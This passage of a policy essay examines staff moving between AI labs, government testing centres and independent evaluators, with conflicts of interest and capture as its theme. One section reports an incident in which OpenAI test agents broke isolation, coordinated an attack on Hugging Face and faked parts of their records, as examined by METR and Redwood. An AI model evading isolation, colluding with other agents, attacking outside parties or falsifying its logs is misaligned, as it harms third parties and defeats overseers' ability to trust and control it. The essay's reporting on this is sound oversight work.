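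OpenAI gains a director who has tested frontier models for the government and takes catastrophic risks seriously. This may well make its models safer. The same knowledge could also help the company do well in CAISI's tests, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether good results came from safer models or from familiarity with the tests.

### How much work recusal leaves

Recusal works best when an agency deals with many companies and can easily divide its work among them. If an agency splits its testing time equally among five labs, an adviser who works for one of them would lose a fifth of her testing work by recusing herself from that lab, and all of it if she also had to avoid its competitors. Because there are few frontier labs, a recusal is likely to extend to all of them. Christiano's recusal from every evaluation is an example.

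Like a company secondee, she could still train staff and improve testing tools. This help is most useful early on, before permanent staff have learned the same skills.

If the conflict covers the whole job, as it did for Sacks, the adviser can do the work only after selling the investments or getting a waiver. Removing the conflict is easier for an investor than for a company's employee, who would have to resign.

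A government can hear a company's opinion without making one of the company's executives an official. American advisory committees can include representatives, who are not government employees and openly speak for a company or another outside group.

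## Can evaluators stay independent when their staff come from and go to AI companies?

The ethics laws that restrict government officials don't cover the staff of private evaluators. A researcher at METR or Apollo Research could test a lab's model on Friday and start work at the lab on Monday, unless her contract forbids it. Each organization writes its own rules on shares, payment and confidentiality.

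### Founders, staff and shares

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, after three years there, to found what became METR. She thought a neutral outside body should develop tests of AI models. She also told TIME (*Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*) that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside. She started alone, under Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and METR became a separate nonprofit in December 2023.

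Barnes still owned OpenAI shares after she left the company. She wrote that she would have sold them sooner, but OpenAI allowed sales only occasionally and didn't let her donate them. In 2021 she had made a legally binding pledge to give away 80 percent of any OpenAI equity. The pledge reduced her conflict of interest but didn't end it, because she would still keep $20,000 if her shares rose by $100,000.

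Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and Apollo have both lost staff to AI companies, though neither started as a spin-off from one. Fabien Roger moved from Redwood to Anthropic, and Mikita Balesni from Apollo to OpenAI. Reliable counts of such moves are hard to find.

METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which UK AISI can't offer. But much of a lab researcher's income comes from shares, which METR can't provide because it is a nonprofit.

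### Who pays for the tests?

METR and Apollo have opposite policies on payment. METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*.

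Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, so Apollo generally charges its clients market rates. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and any separate grant or investment from a company it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company must recuse themselves from evaluating it. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

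Apollo's rules guard well against bribery but less well against the pressure to win repeat business. A lab that dislikes a report can't refuse to pay for it, but it can hire someone else next time. METR doesn't face that pressure, and it depends on labs much more for access than for money. It does accept free use of the labs' models, including about $400,000 worth for one investigation at OpenAI. METR could have paid for that itself, since it is less than 1 percent of the $71 million, but it could not have bought the unpublished records that OpenAI let it read.

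METR promises to reduce its conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. It also has to keep one lab's secrets from another. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. The strictest level keeps information from most of METR's staff.

### Mechanize and the funders who joined Anthropic

In 2025 three former researchers at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, caused an argument by founding a company called Mechanize. Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil planned to build simulated workplaces where AI agents could learn office jobs, and to sell these simulations to AI developers. Their stated goal was to automate all work, which they argued would make people far richer.

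Critics objected that donors had supported Epoch to help society prepare for advanced AI, and that its former staff would now speed up its development. Epoch publishes most of its research, so labs could already learn from it. But the founders also took skills that are hard to confine to safety work, because someone who can design a difficult test for an AI agent can usually design a good training exercise too.

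Epoch had already faced a dispute over its independence. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics, and had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch did not make this clear until after OpenAI had announced a high score on the test. Besiroglu, who was still at Epoch then, admitted that Epoch should have been more open.

Funders of safety research also have close ties to labs. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for much of the field, including work at Redwood. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Joe Carlsmith, a senior adviser at the foundation, followed later that year to help shape Claude's character and values.

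Carlsmith's critics were particularly concerned about shares, arguing that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe should not lose a fortune if the answer is no. Others replied that good researchers would choose other work if labs paid safety staff much less than their colleagues. A lab could partly meet both concerns by paying safety staff more cash and fewer shares.

These moves matter to evaluators because a small nonprofit may hesitate to criticize a company where its funder's former leaders work. Open Philanthropy barred its staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list, but that rule can't prevent this hesitation, which comes from friendship and respect.

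### What METR and Redwood could investigate at OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood to examine the incident, and all three published their findings on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

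Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR spent six days at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. A day before they agreed terms, METR had published its view of what a thorough investigation would need, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarized. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out what they got:

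| What METR wanted for a thorough investigation | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, covering most of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behavior in training were out of scope |

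The investigators got more access as they worked. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided many more transcripts. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the internal model either, because it had shut the model down after the attack.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, almost all about the agents' behavior. OpenAI added one about whether the test had encouraged the agents to misbehave. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes. They would have been most likely to criticize OpenAI on those subjects.

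The report still contains facts that embarrass OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents faked parts of their records in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts. But the investigators did not say whether OpenAI was careless, and they praised it for setting "an excellent precedent".

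OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version had contained more than 100. The investigators said they knew of no important redactions beyond those they had marked.

In a footnote, METR acknowledged that its relationships with companies had affected its judgment. The investigators wanted to protect future access for themselves and others, and worried that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by their substantive conclusions. This admission is better evidence of influence than any career history. Staff moving between companies and evaluators doesn't seem to explain the influence, since Cotra had come to METR from Open Philanthropy and Greenblatt from Redwood, not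 from OpenAI.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States and doesn't need an airline's goodwill to investigate the next one.

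METR has been blunter when a lab asked it to judge the lab's own reasoning. In May 2026, it reviewed a section of an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR thought that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. This case shows only that a lab won't necessarily shut out an evaluator that criticizes it.

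### Evaluators with desks inside the labs

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. As of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over what these "embedded" evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

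The agreements that followed vary widely. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described Anthropic's on October 15. OpenAI announced its own on November 16, and Zvi Mowshowitz quoted many of its terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator and lab | Work | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access like that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Its findings, without a veto, after narrow redactions |
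| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models secretly work against their developers | Two reports, after redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Search for misbehavior in one large training run | Terms not stated in OpenAI's quoted summary |
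| Transluce at OpenAI | Six-week review of tests that OpenAI runs after training | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study of models' inner workings during training | General lessons, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR's six people at Anthropic remain METR employees. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. If they think a redaction goes too far, they can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

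Apollo can also explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. But it can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing but not how serious it was.

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, and the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The projects could be a first step towards broader access. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another assessment but not yet on its scope.

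The first embedded evaluator Anthropic has named raises a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic will pay Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to do the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. By that standard, Accenture's ownership makes Faculty a poor choice, however good its staff are.

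The labs fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reported that the labs had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. The restriction protects Anthropic but makes it harder for METR to notice that two labs have the same problem.

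Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of rotating examiners, and that six people can't audit a frontier lab. Evaluators who share an office with a lab's safety team for months also risk the cultural capture that Kwak feared among bank examiners. Rotating evaluators would help, but METR has few people available to do this.

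Evaluators also need lab employees who are willing to talk to them. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

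Balesni had been an evaluator, and Korbak had worked at UK AISI. People who move from evaluators to labs can help their old profession because they know what outsiders need to ask for. If OpenAI's account is right, they may also be tempted to share more than their employer allows.

### The one-year rule for financial auditors

Accountants have faced a similar problem for much longer. A company pays the firm that audits its accounts, and auditors often leave to work for clients. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, had a chief accounting officer who came from its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

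Congress responded in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under section 206, an accounting firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or another top accounting officer worked on its audit for that firm during the year before the current audit began. People can still take these jobs, but a company that hires one of its auditors too soon must find another accounting firm to audit it.

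In *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals*, Menon and Williams (2004) studied companies whose officers or directors included a former partner of their audit firm. These companies made larger unexplained accounting adjustments than others, which can be a sign that managers are manipulating profits. They were also more likely to just meet analysts' profit forecasts. The former partners may have known how to get past the audit, or their old colleagues may have trusted them too much. Alternatively, companies with aggressive accounting may prefer to hire former audit partners.

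By contrast, *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no sign of unusual manipulation at companies that hired financial executives directly from their auditors. Both studies used data from before the one-year rule, so they can't show whether it works.

A similar rule for AI could let a lab get rid of its toughest evaluator by hiring one person. If a METR researcher criticized a lab and the lab then hired her to run its safety team, the auditors' rule would bar METR from evaluating that lab for a year. A large company that loses its auditor can turn to another big accounting firm, but only a handful of organizations can evaluate frontier models.

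Putting the waiting period on the individual would be safer. Evaluators could contractually bar staff from joining a lab for six or twelve months after assessing it, and could pay them during that time. METR's new funding might cover this for a few people. Evaluators could also publish where their former staff go, which would cost almost nothing and would let researchers study whether those staff had favored their future employers.

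California's 2025 transparency law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they use outside assessors and to state in their reports on new models how much outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require an audit or set rules on evaluators' shareholdings, fees or later jobs, so a lab could comply by naming an evaluator that also sells it other services.

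## What happens to government expertise when AI staff leave?

The US government hired more than 250 people for AI work in 2023 and 2024, and it is unclear how many are still there. President Biden ordered the hiring in his October 2023 executive order on AI. The White House counted more than 150 hires by April 2024 and more than 250 by that October. That figure included "AI-enabling" staff, whose work supported AI projects, so probably only a small share of the hires could have tested a frontier model.

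Most of these recruits had little job protection. New federal employees serve a trial period, usually one or two years, during which an agency can dismiss them fairly easily. Many of the recruits were still in that period in February 2025, when the Trump administration began dismissing recent hires across the government. According to press reports that month, NIST, the parent body of the US AI Safety Institute, was expected to lose about 500 people this way, and in early March it dismissed 73.

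The digital teams fared worse. Trump turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service on his first day in office, and about 40 of its staff lost their jobs in mid-February. Another 21 resigned together on February 25, writing that they would not use their skills to "compromise core government systems". On March 1 the administration closed 18F, which had about 90 employees. Neither team tested frontier models, but the Digital Service had helped other agencies recruit technical specialists, so its losses also made it harder for those agencies to replace people who left.

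No agency seems to have published a count of the AI hires who stayed. The government lost more than 16,500 IT workers, but that figure covers a much larger group than the AI hires. Some of the AI hires had fixed-term posts and would have left by 2026 whoever was president.

### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

The government's AI testing center has had particular trouble keeping a leader. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left soon after Trump took office. NIST also had no permanent head. Craig Burkhardt became acting director in January 2025, according to NIST's *Our Leadership Team*, and Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, did not take over until June 30, 2026.

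In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns to lead the center, by then called CAISI. Burns had worked at OpenAI and, since December 2024, at Anthropic, which the Pentagon had recently blacklisted. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House asked him to resign after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. He had been in the job for four days, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reported.

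Commerce Department officials said the department changed its plan and selected someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org*, Daily Signal). Their account and the Post's differ on whether he had started the job. Neither suggests that he did anything wrong, and the department thanked him for his willingness to serve. His LinkedIn profile listed his time at Anthropic, so if the Post is right, the White House learned of it very late even though it was public.

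His replacement was Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall had also spent several years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, and then advised the deputy commerce secretary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director, NIST Chief Raman to Serve as Acting Head* (Bennet, 2026). He knew government science well, but the published accounts of his career include no work at a frontier lab.

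The department confirmed on July 20 that Fall had resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks (*Scoop*). But in April the department had announced Fall as CAISI's "next Director" without calling him temporary. Johnson noted in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the department gave no details about why he left. Raman became acting head of the center while still running NIST, and was doing both jobs in November.

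### The halt to publication and the move towards the White House

CAISI had begun to lose its public role while Fall was in charge. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for testing before release. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order on AI security, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

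Trump signed that order on June 2, directing the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to create a classified process to measure what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. CAISI's staff continued to test models internally.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker. But CAISI's reports had also warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised this in a June 26 letter asking the administration to let the center publish its research where possible. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and only copied Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes the center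 (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

Because of the halt, the public had to rely on a company that summer for news of a government test. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, then lifted them two to three weeks later. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before the controls began, but Transformer found that CAISI's work had little influence on the decision. According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, Anthropic then announced that CAISI's researchers agreed the company's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Without a published assessment, outsiders couldn't check whether the testers had added any reservations.

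The center also had little part in Gold Eagle, a new White House program that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities. When the program began in July, the list of participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

Meanwhile, the White House was taking a larger role in running the center. In about April, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it jointly with him, according to an October report by The Information that CNA relayed. The three senior officials the administration planned to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed the change on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

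In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* cited two former officials who said the administration had asked staff at the center, now called CAISI, to report informally to a White House office. It is not clear whether this was the October plan or a broader arrangement. Critics feared the White House might soften or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Both could happen, because a president who pays attention to the center has more reason to fund it and to care what it finds.

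Cairncross lost his own job later that month. The Hindustan Times reported, citing a person familiar with the decision, that Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials for the job. He had spent much of his career at the Republican National Committee. His successor, Kirsten Davies, was chief information officer at the Pentagon and had been a senior cybersecurity executive at companies including Unilever. She may well understand the center's work better than he did, but its staff had to adjust to another change in the White House.

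Outsiders can't easily find out what role the center still has. The administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Why these people left

Most of these people, including the recent hires at NIST and the staff of 18F, lost their jobs in a general effort to shrink the government, despite their knowledge of technology. Higher pay would not have kept them. Within a year the same administration was using Tech Force to recruit engineers with similar skills.

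Burns's case seems to reflect political distrust of Anthropic more than of labs in general. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety after the administration removed Burns. An OpenAI researcher recruited by the center might still feel welcome, but one from Anthropic would have to consider that the White House could remove her over a dispute she had no part in.

Reorganization can lead people to quit. The 21 people who resigned from the Digital Service objected to what their team had become. Moving three officials from CAISSI to the White House would keep their skills in government but could separate them from the testers they lead.

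People probably leave for better offers more often than the known cases suggest, because a junior engineer who moves to a lab rarely makes the news. Demand for government testers is also likely to grow. Companies that signed the White House accord promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Government testers are among the few people with suitable experience.

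It is less clear why Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser on AI, left in 2026. Zakrzewski reported in The Washington Post that by June, new models' skill at finding security flaws had led some officials to reconsider the approach that Krishnan and other advisers with Silicon Valley ties had promoted. This may have weakened his position, but it doesn't show why he left. AP described his and David Sacks's expertise as leading technology investments rather than evaluating models, so the White House lost industry contacts more than technical skill when they left.

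### How turnover harms performance

Career officials often leave after an election even when nobody forces them out. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2021) used federal personnel records from 1988 to 2011 and found that presidential elections increased departures among senior career staff, especially at the start of a term and in agencies whose views differed from the new president's. The study did not measure whether the agencies' work got worse.

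Evidence about performance comes from a very different setting, Brazilian local government. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares towns where a new party narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it narrowly lost. Such close results are partly luck, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be similar. Where the party changed, schools run by the town replaced more of their staff, and pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. There was no such drop at local schools that the mayor didn't control.

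That last comparison makes it unlikely that a town-wide problem, such as a weak economy, caused the lower scores, but it can't fully separate the loss of staff from other changes a new mayor made in the schools. The effect was also small. Teaching may be a poor guide to AI testing, because Brazil has many teachers and a town can replace one fairly quickly. I expect a larger effect in a team where only two or three people understand a particular danger, but no study has tested this.

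Short stays also leave less time for fully useful work, because new staff need time to learn. Suppose a tester needs six months to become fully useful. That is a sixth of a three-year stay but half of a one-year stay, after which her colleagues must train someone else. A director who stays for three months, as Fall did, may leave before fully learning the job.

### Test methods, lab contacts and security clearances

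When a tester leaves, the government keeps her code but loses some of her judgment. She may know which failures show a real limit in a model and which come from a faulty tool, or how long to keep attacking a safeguard before concluding that it works. The UK AISI staff who built Zero Energy, the simulated network that two OpenAI models solved, are probably the people best able to design a harder one.

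Good written records reduce this loss, and publishing gives a team a reason to write them. Publishing also lets outside researchers find mistakes and continue the work if the team breaks up. NDTV reported that CAISI had revealed little about how it evaluated language models even before Fall left. The halt to publication therefore removed a protection that was already weak.

Relationships with labs are harder to write down. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the American center since the Biden administration, and OpenAI urged officials to preserve its role, according to the Hindustan Times. A lab's engineers may warn a tester they trust about a problem before putting it in a formal report. Such trust matters especially when testing is voluntary, because a newcomer can't demand the same information.

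Staff with security clearances take a long time to replace. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, lost about a third of its workforce. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary said that it probably needed around 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences* reported that about 250 prospective hires were still waiting for clearance in September. CISA has since added more than 200 people to critical roles, after months without them.

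### Why UK AISI has been more stable

A Conservative government founded UK AISI, and two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, kept it. Burnham's government also moved it closer to the Prime Minister.

British civil servants normally keep their jobs when the government changes. UK AISI's senior departures have also been less abrupt than CAISI's, since Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung both stayed on as advisers. The institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI in mid-2026, according to Transformer, so it could lose a specialist with less disruption.

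Transformer noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. These counts are only a rough measure of the two teams' skill, because CAISI had less money and may have reported some findings privately.

UK AISI still depends on the government's goodwill. No statute protects it, and it has been through only one change of governing party. A prime minister who distrusted it could cut its budget or tell it to stop publishing.

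Some members of Congress want to make the center permanent by law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write the center's current duties into statute, authorize $20 million for it, and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. The law would make the center harder to abolish and might reassure recruits that their jobs would last. It would not by itself have saved Burns's job, since an administration could still choose the director. To protect the center's findings as well, Congress would need to set a deadline for publishing them and limit what officials could remove from them.

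## Do these movements build state capacity or help industry capture its regulators?

Congress could protect CAISI's budget and publications by law, but that wouldn't settle whether the center should hire from the companies it tests. Supporters say such hiring builds state capacity, and critics say it leads to regulatory capture. Both can be right about the same recruit, so evidence for one argument isn't necessarily evidence against the other.

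### The argument for capacity

Supporters first argue that testing frontier models takes skills found mainly in labs. This is true of some skills, because people who have trained a large model know what tends to go wrong, and hardly anyone outside the labs has done that work on the same scale. But some expertise comes from elsewhere. Xander Davies joined UK AISI straight from university, and government scientists know more than labs do about some weapons. The argument is strongest for judging a lab's own work, such as whether its safety tests were hard enough.

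Supporters also say that governments can't train people in time. A government that had waited for trainees in 2023 would have had nobody to build a test like Zero Energy, UK AISI's simulated company network. But the institute is now three years old, long enough to have trained the graduates who joined at the start. Experienced recruits probably had to teach them, so the time training takes is a better argument for hiring from labs early than for relying on labs permanently.

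The last claim is that recruits use their skills to benefit the public. Much of the evidence comes from recruits themselves, who naturally describe their motives favorably. The flaws that UK AISI has found in new models are better evidence. But a recruit can do excellent work overall and still treat one company leniently, as some patent examiners did.

Dean Ball opposed a central AI regulator, but conceded in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the British and American institutes had "by most accounts, staffed themselves ably". He therefore didn't count hiring among the problems unique to government.

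### The argument for capture

Critics think recruits bring the labs' view of which risks matter. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on private regulators for AI, warns that regulators and companies draw on the same people, which can lead to "group-think about what the risks are", but it doesn't test this. Geoffrey Irving's remark about his "AI lab blinders" is better evidence because he was describing his own time at UK AISI, though he also said he had lost them there. Recruits who left a lab because they distrusted the race between companies may reject many of its views but still share its assumptions about method, such as how much a test of a finished model can reveal.

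Critics also expect recruits to go back to industry. A recruit who hopes to return has a reason to please labs, even if she never goes back. Elizabeth Kelly went to Anthropic, but the best-known people to leave UK AISI have mostly not joined labs, and little is known about where junior staff go.

The third worry is that lab recruits crowd out other experts. An agency with $10 million a year can't hire many people, and money it spends on machine learning engineers can't pay for specialists in discrimination or labor markets. But governments choose these agencies' tasks. British ministers put "security" in their institute's name, and blaming lab recruits for its priorities would require evidence that the recruits had argued for them. Nobody seems to have measured how much crowding out has happened.

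### What research on AI policy has found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They asked how the AI industry was influencing policy, mainly in the United States. The interviewees worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none then worked for a company that developed general-purpose models.

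| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through universities | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials get | 9 |
| Status: officials defer to experts or admired executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

The revolving door was not among the six most common answers in Wei and colleagues' interviews with experts. Some experts thought it wasn't yet a major issue, while others expected it to grow once governments had binding rules to enforce. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible experts were both independent of the industry and unlikely to seek jobs there after leaving government. Nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in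 finance. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

These interviews record what experts believe about capture but do not measure it, and they took place before most of the recent moves between labs and governments. The channels also overlap, since a former lab employee in government could help set the agenda without lobbying anyone.

A former congressional staffer said that adding technical experts to congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. This fits both arguments, because an expert might talk an office out of a rule that wouldn't work, which is state capacity, or out of a good rule that would cost labs money, which may be capture. We would have to examine the rule itself to know which had happened.

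Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. He had been a critic of the technology industry, but after leaving office he became involved with the French AI company Mistral. Wei and colleagues report that he then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would exempt Mistral from some requirements. This case comes closer than most to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, because it connects a former official with a specific rule that Mistral wanted. Proving capture would still require evidence that his lobbying changed the law and that the change harmed the public.

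Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, sorted 100 news articles using a list of 27 ways companies can influence regulation. They counted 249 instances of these, of which 10 were revolving-door cases: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. Six of the 10 came from 25 articles that researchers had shared because they concerned capture, and only four came from the 75 Reuters articles that the team chose more systematically.

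Two people labeled each article separately. They chose exactly the same labels for 21 articles and had no label in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. This suggests even specialists often disagree about what counts as capture. Birhane and colleagues say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs. News articles are also a poor way to count staff moves, since most hires never make the news.

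The newest study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), analyzes 2,664 public comments on possible AI rules and other requests for advice from 10 US agencies. Comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and governments contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, we might expect business comments to contain more of it.

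These results count against one form of capture, in which companies use public comments to overwhelm officials with information. They don't show that companies lack influence, since a company that employs a former official may prefer to explain its case in a meeting, where it doesn't have to cite sources. Tran and colleagues did not measure the comments' effect on regulators, partly because many of the proposals have not led to a rule.

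Other work explains why AI regulation might be vulnerable to capture without showing that capture has happened. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that interest groups drive lawmaking, and that large technology companies, as the best organized of these groups, are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them. He concludes that governments should rely mainly on existing general laws, such as those on fraud and injury. But a court hearing a case about a harmful model would still need independent experts who understood the model.

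### Does a focus on catastrophic risk help the labs?

Some critics think AI labs benefit when officials concentrate on catastrophic risks. According to Tran and colleagues, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favor AI companies. A lab can then take part in tests of whether its model might help someone build a weapon, while officials pay less attention to its use of personal data or its effect on workers. The lab's former employees may contribute to this focus in good faith, because catastrophic risks are what they worked on and know best.

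But many people in the industry play these risks down. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said executives who opposed regulation promoted the views of "builders", who supposedly understood AI too well to fear it. People in the industry wouldn't play down the risks if fear of catastrophe helped every company. Such fear may help a lab that sells itself as careful but hurt an investor in hundreds of start-ups.

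Another version of the criticism is that labs want strict safety rules to keep out smaller rivals. Only three interviewees discussed companies' use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted this explanation. One pointed out that regulatory barriers matter little when training a model already costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees were more worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none.

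The answer depends largely on what officials do about the risks. A law that let a regulator block dangerous models would restrict the labs, whoever first proposed it. Voluntary tests burden them much less and can reassure customers. Britain and the United States have mostly chosen voluntary tests. This fits Yew and Judge's argument, but it also fits the simpler explanation that both governments wanted investment and were reluctant to regulate.

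### How UK AISI has treated the labs

The institute's conduct is better evidence of whether industry has captured it than its staff's careers are. Irving and Jade Leung had both worked at OpenAI, but the institute still found several of the vulnerabilities that OpenAI listed in its report on GPT-5.6.

This is good evidence against the crudest form of the capture argument, in which recruits protect their old employers. It is weaker evidence against subtle favoritism, because the public learned of these flaws from OpenAI's own report, and a lab benefits when someone finds a flaw before its customers do. Findings that a lab disputed or wanted to keep private would be the most revealing.

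The cyberattack test that two OpenAI models solved is also ambiguous, because publishing the result both warned the public that the models could be dangerous and advertised how capable they were. A report of a failed safeguard would embarrass a lab more.

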